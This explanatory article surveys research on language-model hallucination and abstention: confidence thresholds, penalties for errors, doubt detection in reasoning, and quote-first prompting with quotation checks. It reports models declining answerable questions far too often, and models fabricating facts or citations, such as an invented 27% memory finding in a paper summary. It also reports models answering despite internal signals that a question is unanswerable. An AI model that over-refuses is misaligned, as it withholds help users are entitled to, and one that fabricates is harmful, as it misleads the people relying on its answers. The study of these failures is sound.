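GPT-5 gave 7 fewer right answers and 30 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, which seems a good trade for most purposes. The result looks worse if you measure only accuracy, which fell for all four models. Claude had the least to gain because it was already declining a third of the questions. It was declining some that it could have answered correctly, since its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt told it to guess.

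The results at L = 3 and L = 9 are less encouraging. With the rule stated and no agreement check, all four models had negative scores at both penalties, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. A model that judged its chances accurately and answered only when they were above 75% would have a positive score at L = 3, because more than three quarters of its answers would be right. Fewer than three quarters of these models' answers at L = 3 must have been right.

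Judging by the table above, the agreement check would help at L = 3. Without a stated rule, it would bring Gemini to about +0.34 (0.61 − 3 × 0.09) and GPT-5 to about zero. At L = 9, all four models would still score below zero, so two matching answers from them aren't enough when an error is that serious.

Kalai and colleagues describe the negative scores as overconfidence, but a model could also get them by answering despite low confidence. Distinguishing the two requires measuring the model's confidence separately from its decision to answer.

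### Do models act on their confidence?

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options and gave them to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The models answered without writing out any reasoning first. In the first round, they had to pick an option. The researchers recorded the probability each model put on its choice, then adjusted these probabilities to match how often the model was right on a separate set of questions.

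The second round added a fifth option for declining. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did, and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o's wrong answers fell from 36% to 13%, but its right answers also fell, from 64% to 30%, and DeepSeek's right answers fell from 68% to 14%. A strong warning without a number can evidently make a model far too cautious.

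Even so, the lower GPT-4o's confidence had been in the first round, the more likely it was to decline in the second. It was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of about 77%. Confidence predicted its choices much better than the question's difficulty did. To test whether confidence causes the decision, the researchers altered Gemma's internal activity as it read each question, pushing it towards a pattern associated with high or low confidence. Gemma declined 66.5% of questions under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7% under the strongest push towards high confidence.

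In the last round, the prompt set an explicit confidence threshold, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. It told the model to silently estimate the probability that its answer was correct and to give the answer only if the estimate was above the threshold. If not, it should reply "5" to ask a better-informed model for advice. GPT-4o declined to answer more often as the threshold rose, and its first-round confidence on a question still helped predict whether it would answer.

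The same prompt barely worked on Gemma, which declined less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases, and 13 of them made Gemma decline more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%. The most effective one, which they used in the main experiment, differs from the original only in phrasing, such as "should your confidence be above" in place of "if you are more than". It is hard to predict from the wording which version will work, so a threshold prompt that works on one model needs to be tested again on the next.

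The models that responded didn't apply the number accurately. A model that is 80% confident should answer until the threshold passes 80%. GPT-4o declined half the time when the threshold was about 46%, Gemma, with its new prompt, at about 54%, and DeepSeek at 76%, which is close to the ideal. All three also shifted gradually from answering to declining, whereas following the rule exactly would produce a sharp switch.

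### A threshold or just a call for caution?

If a stated percentage works as a threshold, a model should decline to answer more often at 90% than at 50%. If it only works as a general call for caution, the two percentages should have about the same effect.

Some of the evidence favors the first reading. GPT-4o and the other models in the study by Kumaran and colleagues declined more as the threshold rose, although Gemma first needed a prompt that worked. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested also declined more, in all cases but one. This doesn't show how much the number itself contributed to the better scores at L = 1, because the experiment had no version that asked for caution without giving a percentage. Part of GPT-5's rise from 0.05 to 0.18 could have come from any mention of declining.

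Moon provides the most direct evidence for the second reading. The study used the prompt wording from the four-model experiment, which includes the instruction "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%" (or another percentage) and the credit for abstaining. Some prompts also restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain". The study tested twelve versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

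| Change to the prompt | Effect on the share of questions declined |
|---|---|
| Adding the "I abstain" line, at a 75% threshold | Rose from 20% to 91% |
| Raising the threshold from 50% to 90%, with the line | Fell by 0.8 percentage points |
| Raising the threshold from 50% to 90%, without the line | Fell by 5.5 percentage points |

Naming the reply mattered far more than the percentage, which had little effect. The line also made the models decline too often. They were right on 35% to 61% of the questions when they had to answer everything, so a model that declines 91% is withholding many correct answers. Their decisions were also inconsistent. Without the line, no fixed level of confidence could explain a given model's decisions on up to 40% of the questions, such as when it declined at a low threshold but answered at a higher one.

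Moon tested whether the models failed to follow the threshold because they didn't know how likely they were to be right. The test showed each model its own answer, gave the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the average was 0.04. The models failed to compare the probability with the threshold, even though both were in the prompt.

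Small model size may not fully explain this insensitivity, despite the contrast with the four leading models. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found much the same insensitivity in ten models that included Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. They varied the stated penalty from 0.1 to 100, which moves the threshold from 9% to 99%. The models still answered almost every question, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

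The conflict may partly come from how the prompts describe the stakes. Wang and colleagues varied a penalty, while Kumaran and colleagues gave the percentage directly and told the model to estimate its confidence first. Moon's *I-CALM* (2026) tested payoff wording on unmodified models and found that they responded far more to a reward for declining than to a penalty for errors. Moon suspects that whether declining earns anything matters more than how much it earns. This can't be the full explanation, because the models Moon tested were given both a percentage and a reward and still ignored the number.

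The evidence suggests that a percentage works as a rough threshold in some capable models and as little more than a warning in many others. Even a model that responds to the percentage doesn't apply it literally. GPT-4o, for example, declined 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%. Running the same questions at 50% and at 90% is an easy way to check a particular model. If the share it declines hardly changes, a plain exit option would probably work just as well.

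### Asking for a confidence figure and applying the threshold oneself

If a model doesn't apply the threshold reliably, a program can do it. The model gives an answer and its confidence, and the program replaces the answer with "I don't know" when the confidence is below t.

Wang and colleagues tried this with the same ten models. The table gives three of their results on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more and adjusted for penalty size. A model that always declined to answer would score zero.

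| Model | Model decides | Program applies the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.69 | −0.00 |

All ten models' scores improved but stayed below zero. The program is limited by the accuracy of the confidence figures it receives, and these were much too high. GPT-4.1-mini's average stated confidence was 91%, and the average gap between its stated confidence and actual accuracy was 84 percentage points. The exam is deliberately difficult, so these gaps are probably larger than in everyday use.

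Asking models to express their confidence in words doesn't appear to solve the problem. Kumaran and colleagues also asked their models to rate each answer using ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings separated right from wrong answers less well than the adjusted probabilities did. They still helped predict when a model would decline to answer, even after accounting for those probabilities, so a model's stated doubts seem to reflect something that affects its behavior, even though they aren't very accurate.

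Showing users the confidence figure and letting them decide whether to trust the answer doesn't stop a model from fabricating. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could invent every answer, attach a confidence of 0% to each, and count as perfectly calibrated. Some users also disregard low-confidence warnings, so withholding the answer may be safer.

It is better to correct the figures using questions with known answers. Moon did this with a related measure, the probability a model gives, when asked in a fresh chat, that its answer is correct. When the corrections were based on the test questions themselves, an outside threshold clearly beat the "I abstain" line at 50%, but its advantage was uncertain at 75% and small at 90%. When the corrections came from one set of trivia questions and the test used another, the outside threshold did worse at 75% than the line did. The known answers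 should therefore come from the same kind of task the model will face.

This means collecting the model's answers and stated confidence on such questions, grouping them by confidence, and counting how many in each group are right. Suppose only 60% of the answers marked "90% confident" are correct. At L = 3, the stated 90% is above the 75% threshold, but the actual 60% is below it. Those answers are worth −0.6 each on average, so the program should replace them with "I don't know".

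## When the model guesses anyway, or declines too often

Given an exit option or a stated penalty, the model may still guess, or it may decline questions it would have answered correctly.

On AA-Omniscience, the test of expert knowledge described earlier, guessing remains common even though every model has permission to decline. In the system prompt, Jackson and colleagues tell the model to be clear if it doesn't know the answer or needs more context or tools, and add that "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The resulting hallucination rates therefore describe models that have already been given a sensible option to decline, rather than models with no instructions.

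The 6,000 questions in the original version cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and each has one short, exact answer. One question asks which county contained the farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas case. The answer is Faulkner County, so "Polk County" counts as wrong. A second model grades the replies and is told to be lenient towards hedged ones. If a model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but that it could be one of two philosophers, the reply counts as declining, so a clearly labeled guess can escape the penalty.

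Artificial Analysis, the firm behind the test, released version 1.1 in October 2026 and removed questions that had become too easy. Rates on this version vary widely. The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 4%, one of the lowest rates. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the test overall, has a rate of about 57%, based on its other published scores.

The page for version 1.1 doesn't reproduce the prompt. The prompt probably still includes the instruction, since the page's definition of the hallucination rate still allows for refusals and the scoring still doesn't penalize them.

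### Choosing a model by its hallucination rate

Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score on version 1.1 despite its high hallucination rate, because it fails on so few questions. At maximum effort, its accuracy is 79% and its net score is 67, so it gets about 12 of every 100 questions wrong. Those 12 are out of only 21 failures, which makes its hallucination rate 57%, give or take a few points for rounding.

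The reverse also happens. The table uses results from the original 2025 paper. The last two columns are calculated from the first two and exclude partly correct answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, out of all questions | Share of definite answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 42% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 44% |

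Haiku had by far the lowest hallucination rate and gave the fewest wrong answers, but when it did answer, it was less likely to be right than either of the other two. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, as having the lowest hallucination rate of all on the older version, at 1%. A model that small can't know much, so it presumably declined nearly every question.

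Which figure matters more depends on what happens after the model declines. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models like Haiku suit systems with search tools, because a question the model declines can go to search instead. If the model answers from memory and users will act on what it says, the share of answers that are right matters more. The subject matters too, since in the 2025 results Claude 4.1 Opus led in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health.

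General rankings are a poor guide to hallucination rates. According to a breakdown by Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, the hallucination rate makes up only 5% of Artificial Analysis' overall Intelligence Index. If the index is a simple weighted average, the gap between a 4% and a 57% hallucination rate changes the score by less than three points.

Changing the model can greatly reduce guessing. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate at maximum effort fell from 92% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. Accuracy also rose by 4 points, so a model can guess less without giving fewer right answers.

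### Why a model answers despite permission to decline

One explanation is that the model has a signal that it should decline, but something else outweighs it. Nguyen and colleagues found usable information about answerability inside small open models, and also looked for the components that determine whether a model answers or declines. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families.

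The researchers put an adjustable dial on the output of each of the many components in a model's layers, and tuned the dials so that the model leaned towards answering answerable questions and declining the rest. They then pushed every dial towards "on", and in a separate run towards "off". They classed components that stayed on despite the push towards "off" as promoting answers, and those that stayed off despite the push towards "on" as promoting refusals. Most components followed the push. The rest, typically about 5% of the total, form what the researchers call the commit-abstain circuit.

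Components that promote answers tend to act in earlier layers than those that promote refusals, which are often too weak to reverse the tendency to answer that has already built up. To test this, the researchers amplified each group up to threefold.

| | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Refusal components amplified | 19.7% | 41.5% |
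| Answer components amplified | 41.8% | 21.0% |

Amplifying the refusal components reduced the rate of answers to unanswerable questions by about ten points and increased unnecessary refusals by about the same amount. A general warning to be careful may have a similar effect, though the study didn't test prompts. At extreme strengths, amplifying the answer components nearly eliminated unnecessary refusals, but even with a thousandfold boost to the refusal components, the model still answered many unanswerable questions.

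When the researchers removed the answer components, the models switched from declining to answering far more often than the reverse, and became worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. These components evidently carry information about whether a question can be answered, as well as pushing the model to answer, so a strong push to answer and a weak push to decline don't fully explain the guessing. The study covers only unanswerable questions, so it doesn't explain why a model gives the wrong birthday when the right one is on record.

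Reasoning models show a similar conflict in the text they write, as with the ladder problem in *AbstentionBench*. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five open reasoning models on mathematics problems with missing or contradictory information. Three were distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 and two were Qwen3 models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The prompt included a good exit option by most standards. It banned extra assumptions, specified when to decline, and told the model to write "I don't know" in the answer box and then give a reason.

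The models still declined only 17% to 54% of the unsolvable problems. Sometimes they made up the missing information, such as a $9.99 handling charge for an appliance, and sometimes they kept reasoning until they reached the length limit. When one problem used the symbol ⊗ without defining it, a model wrote that the definition was missing and that the problem might lack information, but then went on guessing what the symbol might mean.

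Liu and colleagues interrupted the failed attempts at various points and demanded an immediate answer. The model correctly declined at one or more of these points in more than half of the attempts that had run out of space, but less often in those that had ended with an invented answer. The researchers also asked the models to explain why each problem was unanswerable, and the models often could. This is weaker evidence because the request reveals that something is wrong with the problem. A more convincing test used simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. By the end of the reasoning, most classifiers could distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems with over 80% accuracy. "Knowingly" in the paper's title may be a bit strong, but the models' internal activity contained information about whether a problem was solvable, and the final answers often didn't reflect it.

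### Catching the doubt in the model's reasoning

If a model writes down doubts but answers anyway, a program can detect those doubts and stop the model. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, compared this approach with adding a line to the prompt: "Answer only if you are confident. Otherwise, say 'I am not sure.'" They tested 12 open reasoning models on four sets of mathematics problems. The table shows how often, on flawed problems, the models declined to answer or the program stopped them.

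| Problem set | No added line | "Answer only if you are confident" | Program watching for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-MC | 6.8% | 5.4% | 70.9% |
| UMWP | 9.0% | 10.1% | 48.7% |
| MiP | 1.1% | 0.5% | 73.4% |
| MMLU (mathematics) | 0.5% | 12.2% | 75.3% |

The added line had almost no effect on three of the sets. Another line, which asked the models to point out unreasonable problems, did about as badly on those three, but on the MMLU problems it raised the rate to 15.5% without reducing accuracy on solvable ones.

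The program uses a list of 102 phrases that signal doubt, such as "impossible to determine". A developer can set it up as follows:

1. Run the model on solvable problems and save its reasoning.
2. Every 250 tokens, divide the number of doubt phrases so far by the number of tokens so far. Keep the highest value from each run.
3. Choose how often the program may interrupt a solvable problem, say 5% of the time, and set the limit so that roughly that share of the saved runs exceeds it. With 99 runs, the limit is the 95th lowest value.
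4. Stop any new run that goes over the limit, and return "I don't know" or a request for more information.

This calibration requires no examples of flawed problems, which helps because nobody can predict every way a question might be flawed. The program stopped 2.6% to 5.5% of the solvable problems. It worked worst on UMWP, where many models finished reasoning before the first check. It also needs access to the reasoning itself, which some commercial services hide or only summarize.

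Liu and colleagues also used UMWP, and the models they tested declined to answer 31% to 82% of its unsolvable problems. Their more detailed prompt may explain part of the difference from the 10% in the table, but the models and grading also differed.

Sometimes a model guesses because it has little doubt. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.0 Flash, attempt 38 kinds of task. After each answer, the models rated their confidence from 1 to 10, along with the effort the task took, their ability to do it and several other qualities. The confidence ratings were too optimistic, and for most models, effort or ability ratings were better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

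On average, the best rating for each model beat confidence by about 7 to 10 percentage points in the chance that a wrong answer gets a worse rating than a right one. The researchers picked the best rating after seeing the results, so anyone choosing one in advance should expect a smaller gain. Effort ratings were most useful for reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence ratings worked better for recalling facts. A program that already withholds low-confidence answers could also ask for an effort rating with little extra overhead.

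### Instructions that work against the exit option

Other instructions in the prompt can also make it harder for a model to decline. The AA-Omniscience prompt asks for "JUST the answer (no explanation)" right before it gives permission to decline. A model that follows the first instruction strictly can't reply "I'm not certain without checking a source". Every model gets both instructions, so the published rates don't separate out the guessing caused by this conflict.

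| Instruction | Problem | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer in one word." | It leaves no room for a caveat. | "Answer in one word, or write UNKNOWN." |
| "Fill in every field." | A field may have no true value. | "Fill in every field. Use null if the document gives no value." |
| "Since the lease lets us leave in March, how much notice must we give?" | It treats an unchecked claim as settled. | "Does the lease let us leave in March? If so, how much notice must we give?" |
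| "Always end with a recommendation." | It rules out declining. | "End with a recommendation, or name the figures you would need to make one." |

The evidence is strongest for required fields, which *PhantomFill* tested directly. The other replacements are common sense, and their effect will vary from model to model. Removing the conflict isn't always enough. Liu and colleagues let models write "I don't know" in the answer box, but most still failed to decline more than half of the unsolvable problems in the main set.

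A premise stated with confidence is particularly easy to miss because the prompt's writer usually believes it. It helps to look for phrases such as "since", "given that" and "as we know", and turn what follows into a question.

### How over-declining arises

Models can decline answerable questions as often as they guess at unanswerable ones. The small models that Nguyen and colleagues tested leaned towards declining 32% of answerable questions and towards answering about 30% of unanswerable ones. The classifier that the researchers trained on the circuit cut the unnecessary refusals to 12.7%. Judging from its overall accuracy, it reduced answers to unanswerable questions much less, to about 25%.

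When a prompt makes a model decline too often, the usual causes are a vague condition and a strong warning. "If you are at all unsure" applies to almost everything, and naming a reply such as "I abstain" was enough to make the small models Moon tested decline 91% of questions. Some over-declining comes from training. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained to decline. One training method, TruthRL, gives a point for a right answer, takes one away for a wrong answer, and normally gives zero for declining. The researchers trained each model three times, with a reward for declining of −0.5, 0 or +0.5. In eight of nine combinations of model and question set, the share of questions answered varied by less than 5 percentage points. If changing the reward in training barely shifts that share, a line in the prompt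 may not shift it much either.

### How to recognize over-declining

A falling error rate doesn't show that the model is declining the right questions. Declining at random would lower it too. Zhang and colleagues therefore track two numbers:

coverage = questions answered ÷ all questions

risk = wrong answers ÷ questions answered

One model might answer 5% of questions and get 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives wrong answers to 0.05% of all questions and the second to 8%, but the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% it was most confident about. A fair comparison of two prompts would need to measure how often their answers are wrong when both answer the same share of questions.

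A stricter instruction can remove more right answers than wrong ones, as happened when Kumaran and colleagues warned GPT-4o that it was "better to be safe than sorry." The last column shows what would have happened if GPT-4o had declined the same number of questions at random.

| Per 100 questions | Must answer | With the warning | Declining at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 64 | 30 | 27.5 |
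| Wrong | 36 | 13 | 15.5 |
| Declined | 0 | 57 | 57 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point | 28 | 17 | 12 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 3 points | −44 | −9 | −19 |

The warning removed 34 right answers and 23 wrong ones. The share of GPT-4o's answers that were wrong fell only from 36% to 30%, so its choices about what to decline were not much better than chance. With a one-point penalty for each error, the warning lowered the score. With a three-point penalty, it raised the score, but declining every question would have scored higher still.

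Both results come from the 57 declined questions. GPT-4o had answered about 60% of them correctly when it could not decline. That is above the 50% threshold for a penalty of 1, so the model should have answered them, but below the 75% threshold for a penalty of 3, where it was right to decline. Readers can check their own prompts the same way by rerunning the declined questions with an instruction to guess. If the share of correct guesses is above the threshold, the prompt is too strict.

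### What fewer errors cost in right answers

As the rule gets stricter, avoiding one more error usually means withholding more correct answers. Zhang and colleagues had a small open reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, answer general-knowledge questions. A program then withheld the answers whose meaning varied most when the model answered the same question again. Their coverage and risk figures give the following results per 100 questions.

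| Answered | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 79 | 63.8 | 15.3 |
| 60 | 55.0 | 5.2 |
| 46 | 44.5 | 1.5 |

Reducing the number of answers from 79 to 60 removes about 10 wrong answers and 9 right ones, which is worthwhile for almost any purpose. Reducing it further to 46 removes fewer than 4 more wrong answers and over 10 more right ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is nearly three times as bad as a right answer is good.

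The balance also depends on how many questions are flawed. On the MMLU problems that Xie and colleagues used, "Answer only if you are confident" raised refusals of flawed problems by about 12 percentage points and lowered accuracy on solvable ones by about 5. If 100 out of 1,000 problems were flawed, the instruction would prevent about 12 invented answers and lose about 45 correct ones. The two effects would be equal if roughly 30% of the problems were flawed. These figures leave out any wrong answers to solvable problems that the instruction also prevented, so the true balance could be better. Even so, an instruction that helps with processing incomplete forms could do harm in a tool whose users mostly ask reasonable questions.

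If a prompt is too strict, the developer can start by narrowing the condition for declining. A model told to decline "if the report gives no revenue figure for 2025" will withhold much less than one told to decline "if you are unsure". The prompt can also ask for a best guess in a separate, clearly labeled field, so that a person can use it and a program can ignore it. If neither change is enough, it may be better to let the model answer everything and have a program decide what to withhold. Zhang and colleagues found that a model trained only for accuracy, with an external filter, had a risk about 1.5 percentage points lower on average than TruthRL at the same coverage. The developer can also adjust the filter later without changing the prompt or the model.

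## Making the model quote its source before it answers

A program that withholds doubtful answers can't catch a fabrication the model states without any sign of doubt. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Sam Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude in April to summarize a paper. The summary reported that poetry improves memory by 27%. The paper, which Illingworth co-wrote, analyzed poems about environmental change from workshops with two community groups. It didn't study memory, and the figure appears nowhere in it. The summary was fluent and specific, and Illingworth says nothing in it would have revealed the error if the paper had been someone else's.

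Illingworth could have asked Claude for the sentence containing the 27% figure and then checked the paper, which has no such sentence. Illingworth doesn't say whether Claude had the paper's full text or was working from memory. A model without the text can invent the quotation too, so the method below is for work from documents that the user supplies.

### The procedure

For documents longer than about 20,000 tokens, Anthropic's guide recommends having Claude extract word-for-word quotes before it starts the task. In one example, Claude reviews a privacy policy by first listing exact quotes relevant to two data protection laws, or writing "No relevant quotes found". It then bases its analysis only on those quotes and cites them by number. In another example, Claude checks a finished draft of a press release. It looks for a quote to support each claim and replaces any claim that has none with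 empty square brackets.

The two examples combine into one prompt:

1. "Copy out, word for word, every passage in the document that bears on my question. Number each one and give its section. Don't shorten passages or join them together."
2. "If there are none, write 'No relevant quotes found' and stop."
3. "Answer using only the numbered quotes. State one fact per sentence, followed by the number of the quote that supports it."
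4. "Check each sentence against its quote. Remove any claim that the quote doesn't fully support, and write [] where it was."

Without "and stop" in the second line, the model could report that it found nothing and then answer from memory. The brackets mark where the model removed something, which the reader may want to look up by hand.

### Does the order matter?

A model generates each word based on the text before it, so quotations placed before the answer can shape it. If the answer comes first, the model may choose quotations because they agree with it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls this post-rationalization. In its example, a model can name the capital of Germany without consulting a document, then cites one that agrees. The citation is correct, but the answer didn't come from the document. A model could look for support for a wrong answer in the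 same way.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a model can be made to cite the wrong passage. A small open model answered questions from five passages and put a citation after every sentence. The researchers then copied four words from one of its sentences into a passage it hadn't cited for that sentence, and asked again. In one case, the model had cited an article about Heath Ledger for the claim that he played the Joker. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary for the claim.

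The citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages, even though the original passage was always still available. Some citations evidently depend on matching words rather than meaning. The experiment didn't test quoting first, so it supports the worry about citing after answering but doesn't show that quoting first fixes the problem.

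The closest comparisons of the two orders give mixed results. *Attribute or Abstain* (Buchmann, Liu and Gurevych, 2024) compared three ways of attaching evidence to answers about long documents. The table shows GPT-4's results on questions about scientific papers.

| When the evidence was chosen | Answer quality (out of 100) | Answers that the evidence supported |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 56 | 83% |
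| Together with the answer | 68 | 76% |
| After the answer | 65 | 68% |

Choosing the evidence first gave the best-supported answers but the fewest good ones. Averaged over all six tasks, it did worst on both answers and evidence. But a search tool chose the evidence in the "before" and "after" versions, and in the "before" version GPT-4 received only the few passages the tool had picked. A model that reads the whole document and picks its own quotations may lose less by quoting first.

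In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025), human reviewers judged that the sources backed every claim in 78% of answers when a later, separate step added or checked the citations, and in 69% when the model cited sources as it wrote. Neither method started by extracting quotations.

No study seems to have tested this technique directly by keeping the model, documents and prompt the same, changing only whether the quotations come before or after the answer, and counting the fabricated claims. Anthropic's *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1* comes near, with a small prompt change that steered the model to the most relevant sentence and raised accuracy from 27% to 98%. But before the change, the model tended not to answer from a single out-of-place sentence, which is almost the opposite of fabrication. Bezerra and Weigang (2025), in *LLMQuoter*, report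 gains from a "quote-first-then-answer" system, but they trained a separate model to do the quoting.

So the case for quoting first rests mainly on how models generate text. It is still a sensible default, because the quotations can be checked before anything depends on them, and the removal step at the end keeps any benefit of a second pass.

### Searching the document for each quotation

Whichever order the model follows, a program can search the document for every quotation, which takes a fraction of a second and involves no judgment. Suppose the lease from the earlier example contains this invented passage:

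> The tenant may end this lease on the break date by giving the landlord at least six months' written notice. The tenant must pay all rent due up to that date. The landlord will return the deposit within 28 days of receiving the keys.

The model makes three claims about it.

| Claim | Quotation given | In the passage? | Supports the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tenant must give at least six months' notice. | "at least six months' written notice" | Yes | Yes |
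| The deposit comes back within 14 days. | "return the deposit within 14 days of receiving the keys" | No | Not a real quotation |
| Leaving early carries no fee. | "The tenant must pay all rent due up to that date." | Yes | No |

The program rejects only the second claim, where the model changed 28 to 14. It accepts the third because the quoted sentence is real, even though a duty to pay rent doesn't rule out a fee. *BatteryLake* (2026), which describes a system for extracting facts about battery experiments, requires that the quotation both occur in the source and entail the extracted value. Otherwise, the system records that the source doesn't state the value. The program's search enforces only the first of these requirements.

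A search for an exact match will also reject some accurate quotations. For example, the apostrophe in "six months'" may be curly in the document and straight in the model's output. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by converting both texts to lower case, standardizing quotation marks and dashes, reducing runs of spaces to one, and removing reference numbers, bullets and table markup. These changes made little difference for most of the 14 models they tested, but for Claude Haiku 4.5, an exact search would have rejected another 24% of quotations.

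One quotation check accepted quotations with an ellipsis in the middle, as long as the pieces appeared in the document in the same order. This is riskier than requiring an unbroken quotation, because "The tenant must … return the deposit within 28 days" could pass as a quotation from a lease that requires the landlord to return the deposit. It is safer to ban ellipses and ask for two separate quotations. A minimum length also helps, since a fragment such as "28 days" could match almost anywhere in a lease.

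Most current models copy accurately. Eleven of the 14 models attached at least one genuine quotation to over 90% of their claims. Very small models copy less accurately. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) found that 52% to 59% of a small model's quotations appeared word for word in the source, depending on the prompt.

Another option is to have a program copy quotations from the document instead of having the model write them. Simon Willison, a software developer, describes this pattern, which is called deterministic quoting. Anthropic's citations feature works similarly. It splits documents into sentences that Claude can point to, and the software then extracts the quoted text. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, this guarantees that each citation points to a real place in a document. This would prevent the altered deposit clause but not the claim about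 the fee.

### Real quotations that don't support the claim

The harder failure is also much more common. Zhang, Chen and colleagues gave the models 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes, along with relevant sections of clinical guidelines, and asked for a word-for-word quotation after every claim. A program checked the quotations, and another language model judged whether they supported the claims. That model's judgments agreed closely with those of two human reviewers on a sample of 70. The last column also counts partly supported claims when a later search found the missing evidence in the sections the model had read.

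| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims fully supported by it | Fully supported after a further search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 78% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 74% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 37% | 85% |
| Kimi K3 | 98% | 33% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 25% | 39% |

Claude Opus 5 copied quotations almost perfectly, but they fully supported little more than a third of its claims and partially supported nearly all the others. In a typical case, Opus wrote that a patient should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy, but the quotation mentioned only the aspirin and its dose. The further search suggests that most such details came from the guidelines and that the model hadn't quoted enough. A reader who sees only the quotation can't tell whether the model invented the missing detail or just didn't quote the passage containing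 it.

The problem was worse in long sentences. Opus's quotations fully supported 59% of its claims under 25 words but only 28% of those of 35 words or more, which is why the prompt above includes "one fact per sentence". Zhang, Chen and colleagues also tried telling the models that the quotations must support every point of a claim. Support improved in most of the models, by varying amounts, but a gap remained. Since these models wrote each claim before its quotation, a quote-first prompt might do better, but the study didn't include one.

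A model can quote its source exactly and still give a wrong answer because of a mismatch as small as a date. *Halo* (2026) gives the example of a model that is asked for a company's 2022-23 earnings but finds a table for 2021-22. Summaries of research also often claim more than their sources do. Illingworth cites a 2025 study in which three models' summaries of medical articles were nearly five times as likely to contain broad generalizations as expert summaries of the same articles.

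A more specific instruction helps a model spot these mismatches. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) had models check legal citations and found that they accepted pages that were merely on the same topic, or invented reasons why a page supported the claim. Under the improved prompt, the models had to check whether the quoted words appeared on the page and whether that specific page supported the claim. They could write that a page "expressly states" something only if those words, or a close paraphrase, were there. On difficult cases, the share of bad citations the models caught rose by 10 to 28 percentage points in one dataset and 7 to 36 in another.

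The check should cover one claim at a time. In *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model*, Zhang, Wang and Meng (2025) used a small program that gave each summary a single score for consistency with its source. The program caught only 32% of the summaries that contained fabrications, because many accurate sentences kept the score high. Scoring shorter segments separately caught more of them.

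### When the document doesn't hold the answer

Allowing the model to reply "No relevant quotes found" works best when the document doesn't address the question. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested over 30 models on this and other problems. They took questions that leading models could answer from a text, then edited the question or the text until no reliable answer was possible. The model then had to decline and pick the right reason from six, such as missing information, a contradiction or a false premise.

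Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest with a single document, at 73.0%, but fell to 36.1% with several documents, where DeepSeek-R1 scored highest at 47.4%. Declining for the wrong reason counted as a failure, so the models declined more often than these figures suggest. Some declined far too often. GPT-4o failed to decline only 4.3% of the time on single documents, but it refused over 60% of the questions it should have answered. Larger models weren't reliably better, and letting Claude reason for longer raised its score by less than a percentage point. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well score higher.

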